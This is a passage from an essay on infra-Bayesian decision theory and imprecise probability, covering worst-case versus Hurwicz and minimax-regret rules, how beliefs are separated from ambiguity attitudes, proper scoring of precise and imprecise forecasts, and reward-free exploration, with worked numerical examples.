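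Shah was right that some results don't need pessimism. In Newcomb's problem, a best-case agent also takes one box if a false prediction leads to infinitely bad utility instead of Nirvana, as Kosoy agreed. But best-case reasoning gives no comparable guarantee about learning.

Learning also distinguishes the nervous gambler from an infra-Bayesian. If the infra-Bayesian's prior includes the law that each face has a probability of 1/10, and it learns its class of laws, it will eventually do about as well as that law allows, but the gambler will be just as nervous after a million rolls. Another reply to Shah made a similar point about the bits that are hard to model: a learning agent would bet on them occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

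The guarantee doesn't determine which laws should be in the prior, or how wide their credal sets should be. An agent may also care which kind of guarantee it gets. Kosoy mentioned an unpublished theorem that nearly any guarantee one might want can be written as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. This makes the theory more general, but it also allows the agent's hypotheses to depend on its goals.

Minimax regret, a rival to the worst-case rule, compares each action with the best one for the actual environment and selects the action whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. In the one-year tiger example, patrols have an expected loss of 16, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 8 or 20, depending on the environment. The largest shortfall is 8 for patrols and 4 for doing nothing, so minimax regret selects doing nothing, whereas the worst-case rule selects patrols.

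Kosoy noted that the worst-case rule can reproduce minimax regret if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. To do this, we subtract from each environment's losses the lowest expected loss achievable there, which is 8 with good connectivity and 16 with poor. The worst-case adjusted loss is then 8 for patrols but only 4 for doing nothing. The logging company would have to subtract different numbers, so the adjusted hypothesis depends on the agent's goals as well as on beliefs about tigers.

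### Different sets behind the same bets

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that considers the best case as well as the worst. For a credal set $C$ and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the value of an option $f$ is

$$V(f)=\alpha\min_{p\in C}\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+(1-\alpha)\max_{p\in C}\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is the worst-case rule, and with $\alpha=0$ it is the best-case rule.

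Ann thinks the probability of drawing black is between 0.3 and 0.7, and puts a weight of 0.75 on the worst case. Ben thinks it is between 0.4 and 0.6 and considers only the worst case. Take a bet with utility $w$ on black and $l$ on white, where $w$ is at least $l$. Ann values it at

$$0.75\,(0.3w+0.7l)+0.25\,(0.7w+0.3l)=0.4w+0.6l$$

Ben's worst case is a probability of 0.4, so he also values the bet at $0.4w+0.6l$. If white pays more, both value the bet at $0.6w+0.4l$. So they make the same choices among all bets on the color of the ball, although Ann's range is twice as wide as Ben's.

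Many other combinations lead to the same choices. If an agent has a range from $a$ to $b$ and gives the worst case a weight of at least 1/2, its bets match those of a pure worst-case agent whose range has the same midpoint and is $2\alpha-1$ times as wide. All of these agents make Ben's choices:

| Range for the probability of black | Weight on the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.75 |
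| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.6 |

The agent in the last row knows nothing about the urn and is only mildly cautious.

Ann and Ben still disagree about the urn. If 35% of the balls are black, Ben's credal set is false and Ann's is true. Ben, unlike Ann, also believes that a bet on black wins at least 40% of the time on average. But an observer who sees only their bets can't tell which of them has which set.

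A wider variety of bets can rule out some combinations. Suppose one urn holds balls of ten colors in unknown proportions, and another holds the same colors in equal numbers. An agent that knows nothing about the first urn and gives the worst case a weight of 0.75 values a bet on any one color at 0.25 for the first urn and 0.1 for the second. A pure worst-case agent can't value all ten bets on the first urn above 0.1, because every distribution gives some color a probability of at most 0.1. Hill notes that people do tend to bet on the unknown urn when there are this many colors, so pure worst-case choice doesn't describe everyone.

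The ambiguity also affects how economists interpret experiments. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analyzed the choices of 154 people who each divided money among three assets 50 times. One asset paid off with a known probability of 1/3, and the other two split the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. If people consider every split possible, the weight on the worst case that best fits their choices is usually just above 1/2, which suggests mild caution. But a weight of 0.55 leads to the same choices as considering only the worst case while putting each uncertain asset's probability between 0.30 and 0.37. On that reading, people are very cautious but nearly sure that the two assets are equally likely to pay off. Dembo and colleagues acknowledge that the weight and the set "cannot be separately identified".

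### Assumptions that separate belief from caution

*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) offers one solution, which is to take the set as given and use the weight to describe the decision maker's attitude. If we know that Ann's range is 0.3 to 0.7, her bets reveal her weight of 0.75. An experimenter might assume that people's beliefs match the information they were given. Hill questions this, because a Bayesian's beliefs always go beyond such information, and it isn't clear why a non-Bayesian's shouldn't.

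Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 axioms fix the weight instead. Under the main one, uncertainty aversion, hedging never makes an agent worse off. Ben values a bet on each color at 0.4, but he values a hedge that pays half as much whichever color is drawn at 0.5. The axioms allow only pure worst-case choice, so applying them to Ann's bets on the urn gives her Ben's set as her beliefs.

Critics doubt that the credal set represents only beliefs. By a standard definition, one agent is more averse to uncertainty than another if, whenever it prefers an uncertain option to a sure one, the other does too. Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci proved in 2002 that, for two worst-case agents with the same utility function, this holds exactly when the more averse agent's set contains the other's. A difference in aversion to uncertainty, which is a matter of taste, therefore appears as a difference between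 the agents' sets.

In Hill's example, someone whose credal set allows any probability of drawing black from an urn with unknown contents would rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones. This seems too cautious, and a range of 0.4 to 0.6 would avoid it. But someone might have the narrower range because they have extra information or because uncertainty doesn't bother them much, and the worst-case model can't distinguish these explanations. Hill thinks this matters for public policy, where experts such as climate scientists are supposed to provide the facts and society the values. If the scientists report a credal set, it may partly reflect their own caution.

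In 2004 Ghirardato and Marinacci, with Fabio Maccheroni, tried to isolate beliefs by finding preferences that no hedge can reverse. Ben prefers a sure 0.55 to a bet on black, which is worth 0.4 to him. Suppose a fair coin decides whether he gets the option he picks or a bet on white. Picking black now gives him an even chance of winning whatever the color, worth 0.5, while picking the sure amount is worth only 0.275 + 0.2 = 0.475, so his preference reverses. If the sure amount is 0.65, he prefers it both without the coin and with it, by 0.525 to 0.5 in the second case, and no other mixture would change his mind. Mixing can reverse his preference only when the sure amount is between 0.4 and 0.6, the two ends of his range for black.

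This method assumes that preferences that survive hedging reveal what the agent believes, and that attitude explains the rest. Ann makes the same choices, so the method also gives her a range of 0.4 to 0.6. But she thinks the probability of black could be 0.7, so she wouldn't agree that a sure 0.65 is clearly better than a bet on black. Hill writes that the set and the weight on the worst case depend on each other in this model, and that a clean separation needs controversial assumptions.

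Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji avoided credal sets in their smooth model of 2005. The agent gives each distribution $p$ a probability $\mu(p)$ and values an option at

$$\sum_p \mu(p)\,\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]\big)$$

Here $\mu$ represents belief, and the curve $\varphi$ represents the agent's attitude to not knowing which distribution is right. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. Suppose an agent thinks the urn is equally likely to be 30% or 70% black, and has $\varphi(x)=-1/x$. It then values a bet on black the same as a sure 0.42.

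The price of this bet doesn't reveal $\mu$, because another agent, who thinks the urn is 40% or 60% black and has $\varphi(x)=-1/x^{14}$, would also value it at about 0.42. The separation requires a further assumption, for instance that we can see how the agent bets on the urn's composition as well as on the ball.

Separating beliefs from attitudes can take a lot of structure, as Ozbek (2026) shows in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*. People become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off, and Ozbek asks whether their beliefs or their attitudes have changed. An observer can tell which from their choices, provided that the eventual outcome would reveal which distribution was right and some further conditions hold. One of these conditions rules out a straight $\varphi$, so the method can't recover the separate distributions considered by an agent who doesn't mind ambiguity.

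Dembo and colleagues point out that in the versions of the smooth model that researchers fit to data, the strength of ambiguity aversion and the scale of utility appear only as a product, so researchers can't estimate either without fixing the other. Hill objects that the model uses $\varphi$, a taste, to explain why people act differently on strong and weak evidence, when belief should explain that difference. An infra-Bayesian would also object to $\mu$, since credal sets are meant for cases where there is no basis for such weights.

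Hill's own proposal replaces the single set with a nested family, in which wider sets represent judgments held with more confidence. The higher the stakes of a decision, the wider the set the agent uses. Suppose someone uses the probability range 0.4 to 0.6 for a \$1 bet on black and 0.3 to 0.7 for a \$10,000 bet. If they could bet instead on an event with a known probability of 0.35, they would choose black for \$1 and the known event for \$10,000. A bolder person with the same beliefs might use the narrower range for both bets. Hill interprets the family of sets as the agent's beliefs, and the rule that matches sets to stakes as a taste, which reflects how willing the agent is to rely on judgments held with limited confidence.

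This separation depends on the assumption that people's willingness to bet on an event can change with the stakes. Most other models rule this out, and an infra-Bayesian with ordinary credal sets makes the same choices if we multiply all its losses by 10,000. Hill's approach also doesn't fully remove the ambiguity between Ann and Ben. Someone who gives the worst case a weight of 0.75 and uses the range 0.3 to 0.7 for \$1 and 0.1 to 0.9 for \$10,000 would make the same bets as the person in the example. So we can identify the family of sets only if we already know how the agent chooses with each set.

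### Inferring goals from behavior

If observers don't know an agent's decision rule, they can also get its goals wrong. Suppose a traveler is indifferent between a week at the seaside and a bet on black from the urn, where the prize is a trip around the world and the loser stays home. We give the trip a utility of 1 and staying home 0. The utility of the seaside must then equal the value of the bet, which depends on the rule we assume:

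| Assumed rule | Inferred utility of the seaside |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a probability of 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst case, 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Weight of 0.75 on the worst case, 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Best case, 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 |

Suppose the traveler is a Bayesian, but an AI assistant assumes the worst-case rule and infers that the seaside has a utility of 0.3. The mistake doesn't matter as long as the assistant uses the same rule and chooses only between the seaside and bets on black. But if someone offers a known 40% chance of the trip, the assistant will take it because 0.4 is more than 0.3, even though the traveler would prefer the seaside.

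A reader of later infra-Bayesian work worried about the reverse problem. The utility function that leads an AI to follow any policy we want depends on how the AI makes decisions, so the utilities that make a worst-case agent behave well may look strange to the people who have to check whether it has learned their values.

Observers can avoid part of this problem by starting with choices where the probabilities are known. The rules in the table then agree, since the credal set contains only one distribution. If the traveler is indifferent between the seaside and a known 50% chance of the trip, the seaside has a utility of 0.5 under every rule. Ozbek's method also starts with known probabilities, and recovers the utility function before beliefs or attitudes to ambiguity.

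Few real choices come with known probabilities, though, and even when they do, philosophers disagree about what to infer from people's choices. According to *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), the orthodox view is that desires for outcomes explain attitudes to risk. A rival view adds a separate risk function, independent of both utility and probability. If the traveler's risk function gives a 50% chance a weight of only 0.25, the utility of the seaside is 0.25.

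## Whether beliefs can be judged apart from their use

Philosophers distinguish epistemic rationality, which means having beliefs that fit the evidence, from instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. If we can evaluate beliefs without mentioning goals, then epistemic rationality must have standards of its own.

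Kosoy doesn't think beliefs can be judged apart from their use. In an exchange with Abram Demski, Kosoy called epistemic rationality "subservient to instrumental rationality" and argued that we should derive standards for belief from standards for action. Infra-Bayesian theory does this by requiring agents to have low regret.

Demski was defending logical induction, a theory that treats the degree of belief in a statement as the market price of a ticket that pays \$1 if the statement is true. The prices are rational if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. This standard doesn't require Bayes' rule, so you could rationally become more confident in a view after sleeping on it, even without seeing anything new.

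Kosoy asked why an agent should care about exploitation by traders if nobody in its environment can make such trades. Demski conceded that this was a weakness and said a formal connection to practical criteria would be welcome. But Demski thought reasoning about exploitability deserved some trust because it leads to properties that seem desirable for other reasons.

Demski pointed out that knowledge is still important in infra-Bayesianism. The theory guarantees that an agent won't do much worse than its most useful partial model predicts, so an agent needs true laws if it wants guarantees it can rely on.

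The two standards give different results for beliefs that affect no decision. One of Demski's examples is an agent that wants someone to press a button eventually, no matter when. A discounted loss can't express this goal, because pressing the button extremely late has almost the same loss as never pressing it. A law can't express "someone eventually presses the button" either, for the same reason that it can't limit an average loss over an infinite future. A market can still price the statement, and traders can keep that price consistent with the price of "someone presses the button today".

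Kosoy doubted that rational agents need such goals, and preferred to fit an account of human values to a good general theory of rationality. Demski didn't want to exclude goals that people might turn out to have. If Kosoy is right, limits on an agent's goals also limit what its hypotheses need to express. That seems a minor loss in this case, since nobody could ever observe that the button stays unpressed forever.

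### Useful beliefs and bribes

If good beliefs are useful ones, a bribe could make a belief good. In *An Instrumentalist Account of How to Weigh Epistemic and Practical Reasons*, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper describe a fisherman with good evidence that the herring will come early this year. A billionaire offers him \$1 million to believe that they will come late. That belief would be very useful to have but a bad guide to when to go fishing.

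Kosoy's standard doesn't usually have this problem. A hypothesis affects an infra-Bayesian agent's loss only through the policy it leads to, unless something in the environment reads the agent's hypotheses and rewards the agent for them. The standard also avoids part of the circularity that Skipper described, in which we need rational beliefs to calculate how useful a belief is. We calculate regret separately for each law, assuming that the law holds, so we don't need to know how likely it is. But we still have to decide which laws to consider.

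Steglich-Petersen and Skipper defend a moderate version of the view that epistemic reasons depend on goals. They argue that evidence gives you a reason to form a belief only if you have some reason to want the truth about the question. Critics reply that almost nobody cares whether the number of herring in the Pacific is odd or even, yet it would still be a mistake to believe without evidence that it is odd. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper can accept this, because they think a belief is permissible only if there is adequate evidence for it, even when there is no point in having the belief. On their view, goals help decide which questions are worth answering, but wanting a particular answer doesn't justify believing it.

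### Scoring a precise forecast

Accuracy looks like a standard that doesn't depend on goals at all. The scoring rules that measure it assign each forecast a penalty that depends on what happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain. Under the quadratic rule, a report of $x$ has a penalty of $(1-x)^2$ if it rains and $x^2$ if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected penalty is

$$0.7(1-x)^2+0.3x^2=(x-0.7)^2+0.21$$

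which is lowest at $x=0.7$, so the forecaster does best by being honest. Under a rule that uses the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, the best report would be 100%:

| Report | Expected quadratic penalty | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A scoring rule is strictly proper if, whatever probability a forecaster has, reporting it is the only way to get the lowest expected penalty. The quadratic rule is strictly proper, and the distance rule isn't.

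Accuracy also suggests an answer to Kosoy's question about traders who don't exist. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.7 to its opposite. This person would pay 1.30 for a pair of tickets of which exactly one will pay 1, and so lose 0.30 whatever happens. The two forecasts have a total quadratic penalty of 0.65 if the event happens and 0.45 if it doesn't. Forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55 would have penalties of 0.605 and 0.405, which are lower in both cases. De Finetti proved in general that a set of probabilities is open to a sure loss exactly when some rival set is certain to have a lower quadratic penalty. Exploitable probabilities are therefore less accurate than they could be, even if no trader exists to exploit them.

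### Whether the score is a loss in disguise

One might suspect that the quadratic penalty is itself a practical loss. Suppose market traders use the forecast to decide whether to cover their stalls. Each trader has a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, and covers the stall if the forecast probability of rain is at least $t$. Covering it on a dry day costs $t$, and leaving it uncovered in the rain costs $1-t$. If the traders' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then twice their average loss is

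$$\int_x^1 2(1-t)\,dt=(1-x)^2\ \text{ if it rains,}\qquad \int_0^x 2t\,dt=x^2\ \text{ if it doesn't}$$

This average is exactly the quadratic penalty. Mark Schervish showed that strictly proper rules correspond to averages like this one, with the thresholds spread differently. Choosing a rule therefore amounts to choosing which decisions matter most.

The choice of scoring rule can change which of two forecasters does better. Suppose the true chance of rain is 10%, and one forecaster says 0% while another says 30%. The 0% forecast does better under the quadratic rule, with an expected penalty of 0.10 against 0.13. The 30% forecast does better under the logarithmic rule, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, because a forecast of 0% has an infinite penalty if it rains. A trader with a threshold of 0.2 would also do better with the 0% forecast, with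 an expected loss of 0.08 against 0.18. But a trader with a threshold of 0.01 would do better with the 30% forecast, with an expected loss of 0.009 against 0.099.

Both rules still give the honest forecast of 10% the lowest expected penalty, and neither trader can do better than to use it. For both forecasts and a Bayesian's hypotheses, goals affect how we rank the inaccurate ones but not which one is best.

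Philosophers disagree about what the mathematics means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes veritism, the view that accuracy is the only fundamental source of epistemic value. On this view, a credence is better the closer it is to 1 if the statement is true, or to 0 if it is false. Ben Levinstein instead used Schervish's result to interpret accuracy as the practical value of the decisions a credence leads to. Both interpretations fit the same score, so its equality with an average of practical losses doesn't show that accuracy is only a means to other things.

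However, state-dependent utility causes the same trouble for forecasts as for bets, because even a strictly proper score assumes something about the forecaster's goals, namely that accuracy matters equally whatever the outcome. Levinstein points out that a person's well-being matters much more to you in a world where you fall in love with them than in one where you never meet. Suppose the quadratic penalty counts nine times as much if it rains. A forecaster who thinks rain has a probability of 0.5 should then report $x=0.9$, because that minimizes the expected penalty, $0.5\times 9(1-x)^2+0.5x^2$.

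### Scoring a credal set

A forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 25% and 75% is much harder to score. Seidenfeld and colleagues first consider a lenient quadratic rule, which applies the upper probability if it rains and the lower one if it doesn't. The penalty is $0.25^2$, or 1/16, in both cases. But a forecaster could avoid any penalty by always saying "between 0% and 100%". To prevent this, we can add the width of the range to the penalty. The forecast of 25% to 75% then has a penalty of 9/16, while a precise forecast of 50% has a penalty of only 1/4, so the forecaster is certain to do better by pretending to have a precise belief.

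Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no continuous, strictly proper rule gives each range a single number as its score. The quadratic rule shows why. It gives a precise forecast $x$ a penalty of $(1-x)^2$ if it rains and $x^2$ if it doesn't, which we can compare with a range's penalties of $a$ if it rains and $b$ if it doesn't.

- If $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$ is less than 1, some precise forecast has a higher penalty than the range in both cases. Someone who believes that forecast does better by reporting the range.
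- If $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$ is at least 1, some precise forecast does at least as well as the range in both cases. Someone who believes the range has no reason to report it.

Miriam Schoenfield proved a similar result, which seems to imply that rationality never requires imprecise credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Konek replies that no single measure of accuracy suits every situation. A measure reflects an attitude to epistemic risk, and different attitudes favor different credal sets. The penalty in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts* (Konek, 2023) is a weighted average of two kinds of error, making false judgments and failing to make true ones. Something other than the facts has to determine the weights.

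Seidenfeld and colleagues say that the problem is "ill-formed without a decision rule". For a forecaster who goes by the worst case, they find a solution that scores the two ends of the range separately. The score for a lower probability $r$ is $(1-r)^2$ if it rains and $1+r^2$ if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$1+r^2-2pr$$

If a forecaster reports $r$ for an event with probability $p$, the expected penalty $1+r^2-2pr$ is highest when $p$ is lowest. A forecaster with a range of 30% to 70% therefore has a worst-case expected penalty of $1+r^2-0.6r$, and minimizes it by reporting $r=0.3$. A matching score for the upper probability makes 0.7 the best report.

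The forecaster has to compare reports by the first score and use the second only to break ties. If the two scores were added, someone with no idea whether it will rain would get a total penalty of 2 for honestly reporting 0% to 100%, but only 1.5 for reporting exactly 50%. No ordinary payment in money can rank reports this way, because even a tiny difference in the first score has to outweigh any difference in the second.

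This solution depends on how the forecaster makes decisions but doesn't specify any use for the forecast, so it is poor evidence that a credal set has meaning only relative to a practical goal. It fits better with the idea that beliefs are hard to separate from caution.

### Paying a forecaster for good decisions

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) includes the person who will use the forecast in its analysis. It starts with a forecaster who prefers one report to another only if the first is at least as good under every distribution in the forecaster's set. The paper proves that, for such a forecaster, a scoring rule can be proper only if it gives every report the same score, which makes the rule useless.

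They then let the user announce a rule for choosing an action given a set of distributions, such as judging each action by its worst case or by an average. The forecaster uses the same rule to compare possible reports and receives a fixed fee plus a share of the user's utility. Honesty is now always among the best strategies, but for any reasonable fixed rule it isn't the only one. Two credal sets that lead the user to the same action earn the same payment. The shopkeeper in the courier example therefore couldn't use this method to find out which of several sets her adviser believed if they all led her to the same action.

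Singh and colleagues make honesty the only best strategy by having the user choose the rule at random after receiving the report. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain between 60% and 80%. The user draws a weight $\lambda$ and acts on the probability $\lambda\times 0.6+(1-\lambda)\times 0.8$. The forecaster wants the user to act on the correct weighted average whatever the weight, and only an honest report of both ends ensures this. The proof requires that each possible distribution has a unique best action, so the user's goal has to be sensitive to every difference in probability.

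The forecaster also has to average expected payments with the user's weights, which an infra-Bayesian wouldn't do. If the user's loss is the quadratic penalty and the forecaster judges reports by their worst case, the best report is exactly 60%, which guarantees an expected penalty of at most 0.24. An honest report would do worse, because whenever the weights led the user to act on a probability above 60%, the expected penalty would exceed 0.24 if the true chance were 60%.

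Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, explain when a precise forecast can replace a set in this way. They argue that we can evaluate imprecise forecasts only relative to a decision problem and a model of where the data come from, not "in the void". In their main model, each outcome has its own probability, drawn from some set, as if someone kept switching between coins with different biases. The imprecision is then a fact about the world rather than about the forecaster's ignorance. The user of the forecast chooses the action with the best worst case, and the forecast's score is the loss from that action.

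For a fixed loss function, one distribution from the set is often enough. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that, under a uniqueness condition, the best forecast is the distribution in the set for which the user's lowest achievable expected loss is highest. With the quadratic penalty, that loss is $p(1-p)$, so if the set runs from 60% to 80%, the best forecast is 60%.

But the reduction to one distribution doesn't always work. Suppose the chance of rain can be anything from 0% to 100%, and the user can bet on rain, bet against it, or decline. A winning bet has a loss of 0 and a losing bet a loss of 1. If declining has a loss of 0.4, a forecast of exactly 50% leads the user to decline, just as the full range does. If declining has a loss of 0.6, every precise forecast makes one of the bets look better than declining, because at least one has an expected loss of 0.5 or less. The user then bets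 and risks a loss of 1, whereas with the full range the user would have declined, for a certain loss of 0.6.

Fröhlich and Williamson also prove that the true set never scores worse than any other forecast, whatever the user's loss function. They show too that any forecast with a different closed convex hull scores strictly worse than the true set under some loss function. So only the true set, or a forecast with the same hull, is among the best for every goal, as only the true probability is in the precise case. A forecaster who has to serve any possible user therefore can't replace the set with a single probability, though one who knows the user's goal may be able to.

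This supports the idea that we can judge credal sets without choosing a particular goal, but it relies on the worst-case rule, both for the user's choices and for the overall score. It also assumes there is a true set to find, which is clearer for a machine that switches between coins than for a law someone adopts because the world is too complicated to model.

Calibration, another common test of forecasts, is simpler to apply but easier to pass. A precise forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) extends this to ranges by requiring the number of rainy days to lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A forecaster who says "20% to 30%" on 100 days passes if it rains on between 20 and 30 of them. This test doesn't depend on a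 goal, but a forecaster who always says "0% to 100%" will always pass it.

Calibration and usefulness can also conflict. If it rains on 75 of 100 days, the range from 60% to 80% is calibrated and the precise forecast of 60% isn't, even though 60% gave the best guarantee under the quadratic penalty. Fröhlich and Williamson, who define calibration by comparing the loss a forecast implies with the loss the user actually incurs, also find that the forecast with the best score need not be calibrated.

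### Learning before the goal is known

If beliefs don't depend on goals, an agent should be able to learn first and receive its goal afterward. Chi Jin and colleagues showed in 2020 that an ordinary reinforcement learner can do this in a world with a finite number of states. The agent explores without any reward and visits every state it can reach with reasonable probability. It can then use its records to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function, without exploring further.

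This flexibility requires more data. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the number of rounds of exploration needed to prepare for every goal grows roughly as $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring factors that depend on the length of a round. For one reward known in advance, it grows roughly as $SA/\varepsilon^2$. In a world with 100 states, preparing for every goal can therefore take on the order of 100 times as much exploration. The agent needs the extra exploration to learn the probability of every next state. If it had only one goal, it would just need to know how good the results of each action are on average.

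The method relies on the world behaving the same way after exploration as during it. An infra-Bayesian agent can't assume this, because Murphy can change the probabilities at any time, within the limits of the law. Suppose a lever turns on either a blue light or a red one. Under one law, the two are equally likely. Under another, the chance of red can be anything from 0 to 1, and Murphy keeps it at 1/2 while the agent explores. The agent then learns that red has a loss of 1 and blue a loss of 0, and that it could use a different lever with a guaranteed loss of 0.6.

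If the agent now has to choose one lever permanently, it will have regret under at least one of the two laws. The first lever has a worst-case loss of 0.5 under the precise law and 1 under the vague one. Choosing it gives a regret of 0.4 under the vague law, while choosing the safe lever gives a regret of 0.1 under the precise law. More exploration doesn't help, because the agent sees the same thing under both laws.

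Murphy could use the same trick even if the agent knew its goal from the start, so ignorance of the goal doesn't cause the problem. But the usual remedy depends on the goal, because the agent has to keep using the lever while watching its losses, and switch if they get too high, as in the proof that infra-bandits are learnable. The agent can still collect records that would be useful for any goal, but unlike the ordinary learner, it can't finish learning before it knows its goal.

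### Imprecision that comes from the evidence

Some people think evidence can warrant imprecise beliefs, whatever the agent wants. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) defines degrees of belief as judgments of how plausible different outcomes are, not as the odds at which someone would bet. He argues that if the evidence doesn't favor one way of weighing conflicting considerations over another, a precise probability would be arbitrary. The case for imprecision is therefore "fundamentally epistemic, not pragmatic".

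DiGiovanni considers someone trying to decide whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A pause might give safety research and political institutions more time. It might also give reckless developers an advantage, or come too early to help much. After a lot of thought, this person can't say that either effect is more likely, but doesn't think they are equally likely.

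Slight new evidence can affect an exact probability and a credal set differently. Suppose an open letter in favor of a pause has nearly 34,000 signatures, and later 40,000. Someone who had thought a good and a bad effect exactly equally likely should now think one more likely, even if the extra signatures are only slight evidence. Someone with a credal set might move from a range of 30% to 70% to one of 31% to 71%, which still doesn't favor either effect.

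DiGiovanni distinguishes this view from infra-Bayesianism, which uses imprecise hypotheses because the world is more complex than the agent. An agent might easily model a coin with an unknown bias, so complexity would give it no reason to use a credal set, but it might still have no evidence for choosing one prior about the bias rather than another. DiGiovanni would be surprised if most infra-Bayesians suspended judgment about the pause without first considering arguments like these.

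The boundaries of a credal set can be arbitrary too, since it isn't obvious why the range should start at 30% and not 28%. DiGiovanni accepts this and thinks that our real beliefs are too vague for any exact model, but argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. That seems right if the range only has to show that the evidence doesn't favor either side. The argument is weaker for an agent that judges actions by their worst case, because its choices depend directly on where the range ends.

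*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues against imprecise credences altogether. Suppose you are offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses \$10 if some claim is true and wins \$15 if it is false. The second wins \$15 if the claim is true and loses \$10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of \$5, so it would be irrational to refuse both. But if you put the claim's probability between 10% and 80%, the worst-case expected result is −\$5 for the first bet and −\$7.50 for the second, so you will refuse both if you judge each bet separately by that result.

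An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this mistake without having a precise probability, because it evaluates whole policies and the policy of taking both bets guarantees at least \$5. So the example shows that an agent with imprecise beliefs has to consider its choices together, not that its beliefs have to be precise. DiGiovanni would also question whether a problem with someone's choices can show that their beliefs don't fit the evidence.

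DiGiovanni argues more generally that we can't use performance to decide which beliefs are rational. To say that precise beliefs lead to better decisions on average, we need a distribution over situations, and the choice of distribution is what is in dispute. This is a good objection to average performance as a standard, but it has less force against Kosoy's guarantees, which hold in every environment that obeys the law rather than on average. However, an agent can rely on such a guarantee only if it has some reason to think that the world obeys one of its laws, and a regret bound can't provide that reason.
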